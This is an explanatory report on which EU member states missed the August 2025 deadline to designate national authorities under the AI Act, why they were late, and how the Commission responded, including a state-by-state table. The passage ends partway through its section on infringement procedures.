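# EU member states that missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate AI Act authorities

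## What did member states have to do by 2 August 2025?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition in the workplace. Of the systems it permits, it sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for law enforcement and some AI built into products such as machinery. Because the Act is a regulation, its rules bind companies directly in all 27 member states, without national laws to repeat them. But each state had until 2 August 2025 to set up or choose its own authorities to enforce those rules, and most missed the deadline.

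### Who enforces what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many products. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, the products and services that people and organisations use. A 2026 amendment has since moved some AI systems to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the national authorities can investigate, request corrective measures and impose penalties. They also take complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. The European Data Protection Supervisor does this job for the EU's own institutions.

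Market surveillance under the AI Act is modelled on product safety law. Article 74 extends the EU's existing market surveillance regulation to AI systems and adds some powers suited to software. Providers of high-risk systems must give an authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its tasks (European Commission, *Article 74*). The authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to judge whether the system conforms, and has exhausted the tests that data and documents allow.

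Article 74 also determines which national body is responsible by default. Where EU safety law already covers a product, the authority that supervises the product also supervises the high-risk AI in it. Financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks and other regulated firms use in direct connection with their financial services. For high-risk systems in policing, border control and justice, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. States can depart from the product and finance defaults if they ensure coordination. Even a government that wanted a single AI regulator therefore had to take several existing bodies into account.

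Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside organisations that must assess some high-risk systems before sale. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, describes notifying authorities as responsible for the procedures that assess and notify these organisations. The name can be confusing because member states also "notify" the Commission of the authorities they have designated, which is an unrelated process.

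### The duties one by one

Most of the duties are in Article 70, with one more in Article 99. They do not all carry a date of their own.

| Duty of the member state | Provision | Date written in the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority | Article 70(1) | None |
| Tell the Commission which authorities these are and what tasks they have | Article 70(2) | None |
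| Publish how to contact the authorities and the single point of contact electronically | Article 70(2) | 2 August 2025 |
| Make one market surveillance authority the single point of contact, and notify the Commission of it | Article 70(2) | None |
| Report on the authorities' money and staff, and on whether these are adequate | Article 70(6) | 2 August 2025, then every two years |
| Notify the rules on penalties | Article 99(2) | "the date of entry into application" |

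The two kinds of authority are together called national competent authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, a state may assign the tasks to one body or several, provided that the authorities act independently and impartially. The single point of contact deals with the public, the Commission and other states on behalf of the whole system, and the Commission must publish a list of these contacts.

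Article 70(3) requires authorities to have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, plus knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. Showing that an authority had such staff was harder than designating one. The resources report had to include an assessment of whether resources were adequate, which the Commission then passes to the European AI Board, a body of member state representatives.

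Article 99 sets the maximum fines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a prohibition, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by companies. Smaller firms face the lower of the two figures. Each member state has to write the national rules for imposing these fines and decide how far public bodies are liable to them. In some legal systems, courts rather than a regulator will impose the fines.

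### Where the date comes from

The deadline to designate authorities follows from Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act begins to apply. Article 70 gives no deadline for designation, and the only date in its paragraph 2 applies to the contact details.

Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the original version of the article, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with earlier or later dates for some parts. The general provisions and the prohibitions apply from 2 February 2025. Five parts apply from 2 August 2025: the governance chapter (Chapter VII, which contains Article 70), the section on notifying authorities, the rules for general-purpose AI models, the confidentiality article, and the penalties chapter, except for the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk AI in products already subject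 to EU safety law apply from 2 August 2027.

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Although the duty to designate only began to apply that day, states also had to publish the authorities' contact details "by" 2 August, which they could not do without first naming the authorities. The Commission has never read the duty differently. In *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), a notice of 1 August 2025, it told states to "designate and empower" their authorities by the next day.

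According to the European Commission's *Recital 179*, the governance provisions start a year before the bulk of the Act applies in August 2026 because the governance infrastructure should be working by then. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still applies the governance and penalties chapters from 2 August 2025.

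The date for the penalty rules is less certain. The Commission treats it as 2 August 2025, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025), read the same provision as giving states until 2 August 2026. Article 99(2) has no calendar date, and "the date of entry into application" could mean that of the penalties chapter or that of the whole Act. Recital 179 leans towards the law firm's reading. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Regulation should apply, and states that penalty rules should be in place "by the date of application of this Regulation". However, it gives that requirement as the reason for applying the penalties chapter a year early, which lends some support to the Commission's reading. A state that had authorities but no penalty rules in August 2025 was therefore late under the Commission's reading, but arguably had not missed the legal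 deadline.

### What there was to enforce on that day

By 2 August 2025, the prohibitions had applied for six months, as had a duty on companies to see to their staff's AI literacy. The obligations on providers of general-purpose models began that day, but the AI Office is responsible for those. Under the original timetable, the transparency rules and most high-risk rules would not apply for another year. National authorities therefore mainly had the prohibitions to enforce.

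Authorities probably could not yet have used the Act's powers to do so. The powers of market surveillance authorities, including those in Article 74, are in Chapter IX, which is not among the early exceptions in Article 113, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. Simmons & Simmons made this argument in March 2025, against what was then the common view. The European Commission had encouraged that view a month earlier, when it wrote in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that the chapters on "governance, enforcement and penalties" would all become applicable on 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from early 2026, also gives 2 August 2025 as the date the prohibitions became enforceable.

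The law firm's reading is stronger, because Article 113 lists by number the chapters that apply early, and non-binding guidelines cannot add to that list. The Commission now agrees. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of national enforcement, expressly including enforcement of the prohibitions, at 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action on the prohibitions when it wrote, but that fits either reading because many states then had no authority in place to act.

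If the powers began only in August 2026, a state without an authority in August 2025 had mainly lost preparation time. People harmed by a prohibited practice had no regulator with clear powers under the Act in any state, including those that met the deadline. However, the Commission's guidelines note that the prohibitions have direct effect, so an affected person could ask a national court for an interim injunction even before any authority existed.

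### The Commission's reminder

About five weeks before the deadline, the European Commission sent every member state a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Roberto Viola, the director-general of the Commission's digital department, signed it electronically on the evening of 25 June 2025. The Commission emailed it the next morning to all 27 permanent representations, the states' embassies to the EU, under the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". Estonia's representation forwarded it to the justice and digital ministry the same day, with a one-line note giving the deadline as 2 August.

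Viola's letter listed three things due by that date: notification of the authorities and the single point of contact, the report on resources, and notification of the penalty rules. Viola also wrote of being "fully aware of the ongoing preparations" in each state. In the annex, the Commission asked for the scope of each authority's competences under the Act and the full name and reference of the legal act that designated it. States that had departed from the default rules of Article 74 for products or finance had to justify the choice and explain how the bodies would coordinate. They also had to give the legal basis in national law for the powers of their market surveillance authorities.

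The questions on notifying authorities covered internal organisation in more detail. States were asked how they kept the authority free of conflicts of interest with the organisations it approves, whether the people who decide on an organisation differed from those who had assessed it, whether the state had delegated the assessment to its national accreditation body, and whether the authority had enough competent staff. A few days before the deadline, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready*, an article for the news service MLex, that the Commission had also supplied a detailed template that states were to use to assess whether their own authorities were adequate.

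The annex included questions for states whose legal act would not be ready. The Commission asked them which steps they had taken, which remained, when they expected to adopt the act, and whether anything foreseeable in their "legislative, administrative or political context" might affect its adoption. It asked the same questions about unfinished penalty laws. By June, the Commission probably expected some states to reach August with a bill still in progress, since officials do not usually draft a form for a case they think will not arise.

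### Four ways to have met the deadline

The annex also shows that a state could have completed only part of the process. Four different events are treated as "meeting the deadline", and they can happen months apart.

A government's choice of authority may be only an announcement or a draft law, and it can still change. For example, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Single point of contact* sets out the tasks that the contact point would have "unless decided otherwise" by the new federal government or the legislature.

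Designation is the national legal act that names an authority and, where necessary, gives it powers. These two things can happen separately, as in Ireland. The Commission's list has named Ireland's Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as the country's single point of contact, with no sign that anything was pending. But the bill Ireland published in February 2026 would, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, give that role to a new AI Office of Ireland and divide enforcement of the prohibitions among the central bank, the data protection commission and others.

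Notification is the message a state sends to the Commission. The Commission invited states to reply even if their legislation was unfinished, so a state could have replied truthfully by 2 August 2025 without having legally designated any authority. A state could also have passed its act but not yet notified the Commission.

Most outsiders look at the Commission's public list, but no state could have appeared on it by the deadline. On 1 August 2025 the Commission was still considering the notifications it had received and promised a list "in due time". The list now exists, but it shows only single points of contact, not whether a state has a notifying authority or has named its other market surveillance authorities. An asterisk marks an entry whose national designation still awaits final adoption; Spain's artificial intelligence supervision agency has appeared with one.

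Member states were legally required to designate their authorities and notify the Commission. Under Article 70, the Commission must keep the list, so a blank beside a country's name is a reason to check its national law but does not by itself prove a breach.

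## Which member states had met the deadline, and which had not?

No official account of which states met the deadline appears to be public. Kroet's Euronews article of 6 August 2025, *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*, reported, citing a Commission official, that some of the 27 states had sent notifications but most seemed to have missed the date. The official named none of them. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI that November also referred only to "delays in designating national competent authorities". Even a notification may be weak evidence that a state had met the deadline, because the Commission's letter of June 2025 had invited replies from states with unfinished laws.

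Working out which states met the deadline therefore means piecing together evidence from national laws and outside surveys. On that evidence, at least 22 of the 27 missed it. Denmark and Lithuania designated their authorities in time. Cyprus probably did, and Ireland and Malta may have.

### The position in the summer of 2025

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a paper for the research site AI-Regulation.com, is the survey closest to the deadline. Pinto searched government and parliamentary websites, press articles and legal blogs from February 2025 until 23 July, ten days before the deadline. By then, thirteen states had not publicly announced any authority: France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden, Estonia, Portugal, Malta, Greece, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania.

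Pinto counted laws separately from announcements. Only Denmark and Lithuania had passed a law. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills in parliament that did not pass by 2 August. Another 13 states were still drafting a law or had not yet sent their draft to parliament, and Pinto found no sign of a bill in the remaining eight.

Some of these figures overstate progress. Pinto notes that the Romanian bill did not deal with AI Act authorities. Among the 14 states whose plans were public, the Bulgarian plan came from a minor party in parliament and the German one from an unofficial draft that predated the 2025 election. The survey could also understate progress, since Pinto relied on public documents and machine translation and could not see unpublished government decisions.

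Cyprus had published no implementing law, but it had announced its authorities and was among the first states to notify the Commission. Article 70 does not require states to designate authorities by statute, so Cyprus could have complied by administrative decision. Malta's compliance is harder to judge. By July 2025, its digital innovation authority and its data protection commissioner had both announced their designations on their own websites, but Pinto found no formal act designating them.

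Ireland announced its 15 authorities on 16 September 2025, more than six weeks late, according to Kroet's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*. The legal designation may predate the announcement. It is in Statutory Instrument No. 366 of 2025, and Ireland numbers its instruments consecutively through the year, so the number suggests a summer date. Pinto did not count Ireland among the states that met the deadline.

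### State by state

The fullest later record is an overview by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to its version of 17 June 2026, three states' laws took effect in the five months after the deadline: Italy's on 10 October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026. The institute calls Italy the first state to pass a national law implementing the Act, but its entry for Denmark describes an earlier one.

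Hungary also missed the deadline, as the late publication of its draft law shows. In 2024 its government had resolved to appoint an unnamed "organisation" to all the roles, but it published the draft only after Pinto's survey closed. The institute cites Government Decree 344/2025 as the designation but gives no date. agentliability-eu (2026), an anonymous tracker, also cites Act LXXV of 2025, in force since 1 December 2025. The tracker contains errors, so that date and its date of January 2025 for Lithuania's legislation are less certain than the others.

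Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, cleared the implementing law in July 2026. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, welcomed this step in *KI-MIG*. The law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) both market surveillance authority and central complaints body.

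The table gives each state's main market surveillance authority or contact point. It shows the position in mid-June 2026, but includes the later German law. The last column shows the Commission's list as archived on 15 April 2026.

| State | Authority | Legal act or latest step | In law by 2 August 2025? | Commission's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | None; AI Service Desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator is a candidate | None | No | Blank |
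| Belgium | Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications (expected) | Coalition agreement 2025–2029 | No | Blank |
| Bulgaria | None | None | No | Blank |
| Croatia | None | None | No | Blank |
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Designation; date unclear | Probably | Listed |
| Czech Republic | Telecommunication Office (proposed) | Legislative proposal | No | Blank |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Law No. 467 of 14 May 2025, in force 2 August 2025 | Yes | Blank |
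| Estonia | None | None | No | Blank |
| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency, with other bodies | Law 1377/2025, in force 1 January 2026 | No | Blank |
| France | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control (proposed) | Legislative proposal | No | Blank |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Implementing law, in force 29 July 2026 | No | Blank |
| Greece | None | Draft expected in June 2026 | No | Blank |
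| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Decree 344/2025; Act LXXV of 2025, in force 1 December 2025 | No | Blank |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as contact; 15 surveillance authorities | Statutory Instrument No. 366 of 2025 | Unclear | Listed |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025, in force 10 October 2025 | No | Listed |
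| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Ministry report with recommendations | In part at most | Listed |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Amendments to two laws, January 2025 | Yes | Listed |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection (proposed) | Bill of December 2024 | No | Asterisk |
| Malta | Digital Innovation Authority | Designation; date unclear | Unclear | Blank |
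| Netherlands | State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure as contact (proposed) | Draft law, April 2026 | No | Blank |
| Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI, a new body (proposed) | Bill; lower house passed it on 11 June 2026 | No | Blank |
| Portugal | National Communications Authority (announced) | Announcement, September 2025 | No | Blank |
| Romania | National Authority for Administration and Regulation in Communication (proposed) | Government memorandum, March 2026 | No | Blank |
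| Slovakia | Office for Digital Integrity (proposed) | Draft law | No | Blank |
| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | Law in force November 2025 | No | Asterisk |
| Spain | AI supervision agency | Agency created 2023; draft law pending | In part | Asterisk |
| Sweden | Post and Telecom Authority (proposed) | Government proposal | No | Blank |

Latvia and Spain are among the 22 states that missed the deadline. They missed it because each also needed a notifying authority, and in June 2026 both still had only a proposal for one. This is more surprising for Spain, which had created a dedicated AI supervisor two years before the deadline.

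In June 2026, the entries for Poland and Ireland were about to change. Poland's bill still needed the upper house's approval. Ireland's planned AI office was due to open by 2 August 2026 and take over from the minister.

### The Commission's list

Kroet reported in September 2025 that the first contact points the Commission published were those of Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By March 2026 the list covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament. The April list also had eight. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were marked with an asterisk, meaning that a decision was pending, while Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had no asterisk. Italy was the only state added in seven months.

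The European Commission's list had fallen behind national law, although the Commission describes it as "updated continuously". Slovenia still had its asterisk about five months after its law took effect. The entries for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were blank, although the Future of Life Institute counted all four as having designated both kinds of authority. Cabas Arráiz, who maps these authorities for Ireland's ADAPT research centre, still found designated authorities missing from the Commission's portals in September 2026 and attributed this to administrative lag during notification (*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, 2026). That may well explain Finland's blank entry. A delay in updating a web page is a less convincing explanation for Denmark, whose law had been in force for eight months by April, and Denmark may not have completed its notification.

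Latvia shows the opposite mismatch. The Commission listed its consumer protection centre without an asterisk, while the institute had found only a ministry report suggesting the centre for the role. Latvia may have made a decision that the institute missed. Both could also be right, because the Commission lists only the contact point, which a state can choose before it settles its surveillance authorities, 12 to 14 of which are envisaged in the Latvian report.

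### Why the counts differ

On 17 June 2026, the institute counted nine states as "clear", 12 as having "partial clarity" and six as "unclear". To count as clear, a state needed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia, and Germany's law would make it the tenth. The six unclear states (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated no authorities. The middle group is too broad to be a good measure of progress, since it includes both Spain, which had a working agency, and Portugal, where a secretary of state had announced a choice.

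Only four states were both clear in the institute's count and on the Commission's list without an asterisk: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy and Lithuania. So although the totals were similar, at eight and nine, the two sources often disagreed about which states had finished.

Counting national AI laws gives a lower figure, but it misses states that did not need a law to designate their authorities. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, surveyed 18 member states in September 2025 and found AI laws only in Denmark and Italy. Its April update (Cullen International, 2026) covered 19 states and added Finland, with proposals in nine more. The update included Ireland but did not list it among the three states with laws, presumably because it had designated its authorities by ministerial instrument.

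In an open letter signed in autumn 2025, epicenter.works and 30 other campaigning organisations wrote that "almost no Member State" had fulfilled its obligations. They were counting penalty laws and properly resourced authorities as well as designations. The statement is plausible by that stricter standard, but it does not mean that almost no state had named an authority.

The law firm CMS concluded that every state had complied. Its *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* refers to an initial EU list of about 2,000 national market surveillance authorities. A list that long almost certainly includes the general product safety regulators that states had notified under older law. Many of them will supervise AI in the products they already cover, but their presence on the list does not show that a state has designated anyone under Article 70.

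In September 2026, Cabas Arráiz's database listed 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU and three neighbouring countries. Bulgaria was the only EU state whose governance it classed as pending or undefined. The database placed Austria, Belgium and Estonia among the states with a centralised model, although the institute had found in June that none of the three had appointed an authority. Unless all three did so over the summer, the database includes bodies that governments were expected to choose but had not yet appointed.

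A seat at EU meetings does not prove that a state had designated its authorities either. In mid-2025, the AI Office asked states to nominate members for the standing groups of national authorities under the AI Board, and advised those that had not finished designating to send people provisionally from the "prospective" authorities.

### Denmark: on time, but incomplete

Denmark met the deadline to have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. Its parliament adopted Law No. 467 on 8 May 2025, and the law took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, the Agency for Digital Government serves as both single point of contact and notifying authority. It also coordinates market surveillance, a task it shares with Denmark's data protection authority and court administration.

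The AI Act's next set of rules, its transparency requirements, began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Denmark had no authority to supervise them. The rules require chatbots to make clear to users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes to carry a label. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a news agency report in a Danish tabloid, quoted the digital ministry as saying that it was still working on appointing supervisory authorities. The previous government had introduced a second bill to set up the supervision, but it lapsed at the March 2026 election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, which begins in October.

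Most likely, Law No. 467 covers the rules that already applied when it took effect, chiefly the prohibitions, and the second bill was to assign responsibility for the rest. If the first law had also made the three bodies responsible for transparency, the ministry would have had no supervisors left to choose. The newspaper's summary that Denmark had not yet appointed national supervision is therefore too broad. The second bill may also be why agentliability-eu described Danish legislation as still pending in April 2026, when one law had been in force for months.

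The gap affects the public's ability to complain. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said the rules already bind companies and public bodies, but that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. A citizen could presumably still complain to the Agency for Digital Government, but it would probably lack the power under Danish law to act.

Andreas Holbak Espersen of Dansk Industri, the Danish employers' confederation, also objected, pointing out that companies cannot put off compliance until the "coming parliamentary year". Espersen said companies should be able to expect that when new rules apply, authorities are in place to administer them and advise on how to comply.

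## Why were so many member states late?

Governments have said very little about why they missed the deadline, so most explanations come from outsiders. Elections, slow parliaments and disputes between regulators each delayed some states. But most states were late because the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

### What governments said and what outsiders inferred

Austria gave the most direct answer. In April 2026, members of its parliament asked the chancellor why the country had still named no authorities. Stocker (2026) replied on 2 June that a bill was being coordinated, and that its drafters had worked closely with the ministries concerned and the bodies that might become authorities. The chancellor could not give final figures for money or staff while that coordination and the budget negotiations continued. He described the state of the work ten months after the deadline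 but did not explain why Austria had no law by the deadline. He also did not answer the members' question about whether Austria had sent the Commission its report on resources.

The German government admitted that it was late but did not explain why. In his covering letter to the federal government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the matter especially urgent, citing the missed deadline, the threat of an infringement procedure, and the need for companies and public bodies to know which authority was responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute records what the Dutch and Polish governments proposed, but gives no reason for their delays.

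Outsiders have been more willing to name causes. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto inferred three, with an example of each: difficulty dividing powers between authorities (France), slow legislation (Luxembourg) and political circumstances (Germany). The law firm DLA Piper wrote in autumn 2025 that Hungary, Czechia, Romania and Bulgaria were delayed, often by "political or administrative transitions".

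A change of government does not explain all four cases. Hungary had no national election between 2022 and April 2026, and its implementing law was in force by December 2025. Czechia voted in October 2025, two months after the deadline.

### Germany: an election, then nine months to a bill

Germany is the clearest example of political disruption. Its governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, the country voted in February 2025, and a new government took office in May, three months before the deadline. The new digital ministry's draft, BMDS (2025), is dated 11 September, almost six weeks after the deadline.

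The ministry then consulted the 16 federal states and industry associations. The cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026, five months after the ministry's draft. In the meantime, members of the left-wing opposition party Die Linke pointed out in a parliamentary question (printed in Bundesregierung, 2025) that no government bill existed and that the draft 2026 budget contained no money for the new tasks.

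Germany's arguments were about the roles of the other authorities, and the choice of lead authority probably didn't cause the delay. The Bundesnetzagentur had already published its provisional tasks as single point of contact, and DLA Piper expected no change to its leading role. Hamburg, one of the federal states, objected that the draft passed over the data protection authorities, and argued that this broke the AI Act's rule on who may supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and justice. The ministry instead proposed an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, and the cabinet kept that proposal.

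The cabinet's bill made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless the law named another authority, but the exceptions were large. The bill kept the AI Act's defaults for products and finance and left the federal states to supervise AI that their own public bodies used. The digital minister, Wildberger, defended this arrangement in the first parliamentary debate on 20 March, saying it used existing expertise and avoided a new "super-authority" (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). He added that any proposal for further centralisation had to take constitutional law into account.

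The states wanted more centralisation. A week later their chamber, the Bundesrat (2026), asked for the clause on product safety authorities to be deleted, so that the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise AI in those products too. Cost was one likely reason. The government estimated that the law would cost public authorities about €49 million a year, including €33 million for the states and municipalities. According to the far-right AfD, the federal government refused to compensate them, citing the constitution.

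The Bundestag's lead committee then heard ten experts on 23 March and approved an amended bill on 10 June, according to its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and Die Linke abstained. The amendments added a joint committee of federal and state authorities and a first review of the new structure within 18 months, but left the division of powers largely intact. The Greens called it incomprehensible that the government had presented its bill only in March 2026, and said they had urged it to act the previous October. The full Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June, the Bundesrat cleared it, and the law took effect on 29 July.

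The election delayed Germany, but the country might well have missed the deadline anyway. The law took effect ten and a half months after the ministry's draft. At that pace, the previous government would have needed a draft by mid-September 2024, about six weeks after the AI Act entered into force and before the coalition collapsed. A government that still had time to meet the deadline might have moved faster. Most of the delay after May 2025 came before parliament was involved, since the new government took nine months to adopt a bill and parliament then took about five months.

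### The Netherlands and Poland

The Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides the work among ten sector authorities, each of which would act as both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The data protection authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure would coordinate the others. DLA Piper had named the same two as the expected coordinators about six months earlier, so a dispute over leadership does not obviously explain the delay.

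Dutch politics may be a better explanation for the Dutch delay. The government fell in June 2025, two months before the deadline, and the country voted that October. Writing rules for ten regulators could also have taken time. Without an explanation from the government, the two causes are hard to separate. Meanwhile, the data protection authority consulted the public on the prohibited practices and worked with ministries and other supervisors on a proposal for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems.

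Poland chose to create a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The plans were already public when Pinto surveyed the member states in July 2025, and by autumn the draft law named the commission and the digital minister as the future authorities. The lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026, the same day the Bundestag passed Germany's. Poland had elected a new president in 2025, but the government had not changed hands since 2023.

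A new commission needs a law, members and a budget before it can do anything. Having to create one can slow a member state down, but some states with an agency already in place were slow too. Germany gave the job to a large existing agency, yet its bill passed the lower house no sooner. Spain did not finish early either, although it had created its AI agency in 2023.

### Laws, rival regulators and money

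A regulator usually needs a basis in national law before it can investigate companies or fine them. In Germany, one act named the authorities and set the rules for fines, so the designation could not take effect until the whole act passed. In Luxembourg, the delay was in parliament, where a bill the government introduced in December 2024 was still pending 18 months later.

But 21 states had not submitted a bill by late July 2025, so few were waiting for parliament when the deadline passed. Denmark and Lithuania also used legislation, and both passed theirs in time. The need for a law made a late start hard to make up, but it does not explain why so many governments started late.

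France is the best-known case of a dispute over powers. Pinto cites a report in the French news service Contexte that the government struggled for months to divide responsibilities among its authorities. By autumn 2025, it planned for the consumer protection directorate to coordinate, the data protection authority to enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, and the medicines agency to supervise medical devices. In June 2026, the plan was still a legislative proposal.

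Belgium settled on a lead regulator much earlier, but that was not enough to get it appointed on time. The government declared in January 2025, six months before the deadline, that the telecoms regulator would be the main authority. Nearly a year and a half after that declaration, it had still not appointed the regulator.

Coordinating many regulators is difficult, but mainly once the system is running. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes cooperation across sectors and borders as a challenge with no easy solution. It quotes Stavros Tsiakkouris, an official in Cyprus's digital ministry, who said that institutional structures differ in each country and "we need to respect them". Having many regulators need not delay designation. Finland spread the work over several existing bodies and finished before most states, while Estonia and Croatia had not designated any authority by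 June 2026.

There is little evidence that money caused delay. Stocker mentioned budget negotiations, but only to explain the lack of figures. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's share of the work came to 43 posts, a small number for a large agency, and the bill left much of the funding to later budgets. The government could therefore name its authorities before settling who would pay for them.

Delay can also cause staff shortages. Pinto notes that an authority without a mandate may have to put off reorganising and recruiting. Some authorities prepared anyway. According to Kroet, Hamburg's data protection authority had begun training staff to test AI systems by August 2025, although it did not yet have a mandate.

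### Did Cyprus and Ireland find a faster way?

Cyprus made one existing body, its Commissioner of Communications, the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. This is about the simplest arrangement the AI Act allows. Cyprus did not have to divide powers between bodies, which may help explain why it notified the Commission so early.

Ireland, by contrast, gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies and named four notifying authorities. It did this through a statutory instrument, which is secondary legislation that a minister can make without taking a bill through parliament. Even if Ireland missed the deadline, it was ahead of most other states, so having many regulators evidently did not prevent it from naming them quickly.

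Ireland used secondary legislation to name its authorities first and left the rest of the work, including the central AI office, to its February 2026 bill. Germany handled both together and had neither in place until July 2026.

Using an existing body seems to have helped, but it did not guarantee speed. All nine states that the Future of Life Institute counted as finished in June 2026 had relied on existing bodies, but so had most of the late ones, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden. States also did not need to use secondary legislation to be on time, since Denmark and Lithuania, the two that most clearly met the deadline, both passed laws.

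These cases are too few to isolate a cause. Cyprus, Ireland, Denmark and Lithuania all have small populations and no federal states to consult, which may matter more than the legal form they chose. The EU's three federal countries, Austria, Belgium and Germany, were all very late. Yet Estonia, which is also small and centralised, was no further along than Austria. At most, the comparison shows that a country could finish early with one authority or 15, and with or without a new law.

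### Did talk of a pause encourage delay?

In their open letter, epicenter.works and 30 other campaigning organisations partly blamed the European Commission. Industry was calling on the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, and the Commission was planning to simplify its digital laws. The organisations argued that governments hesitated because they feared "their efforts may be wasted" if the EU delayed or amended the Act. They also accused the Commission of failing to respond to Hungary's use of biometric surveillance. The summary in *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi on 23 September, said more bluntly that states were missing deadlines "as the Commission cheers them on".

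The signatories wrote that governments delaying their laws were breaching their obligations and strengthening the case for a pause. They described a "vicious cycle" in which the stronger case for a pause then gave other governments a reason to wait. Neither the Commission nor any government appears to have replied to the letter publicly.

The timing counts against the charge as an explanation for the missed deadline. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, three and a half months after the deadline. The letter blamed the talk that preceded the proposal, which was public by the summer of 2025, but a law due to be in force by August would normally have needed a draft well before the summer. Denmark had adopted its law by early May. Since 21 states had yet to submit a bill in late July, most of the delay must have built up before the summer.

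The charge is more plausible for the months that followed. Slovenia, Hungary and Finland had laws take effect between November 2025 and 1 January 2026, but they had begun that work before the Omnibus. No other state is known to have finished between then and mid-June 2026. Governments may have been waiting, or they may just have been slow. The letter named no government that had said it was holding back.

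Governments' own statements are mixed evidence for the charge. Wildberger told the Bundestag that Germany wanted changes to the Act through the Omnibus, but that "quite independently of that" the law already required it to name its authorities. In Austria, Stocker was asked who was checking high-risk systems while the country had no market surveillance authority. He replied that the rules for those systems did not yet apply and that the EU was negotiating to postpone them to 2027. He did not offer this as a reason for the delay, but his answer suggests that the expected postponement made the missing authority seem less urgent.

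## What did the Commission do about the delay, and what did the Digital Omnibus change?

The European Commission had warned states that it could take legal action, but there is no public sign that it had opened a case against any of them by early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline. It kept working with the late governments instead. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because so many national authorities were missing, but did not change the duty to designate them.

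### How the Commission can take a state to court

On its web page about market surveillance authorities, the European Commission warned that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" if a state failed to designate one by the deadline. The Commission was not obliged to do so, since it chooses which breaches to pursue and when.

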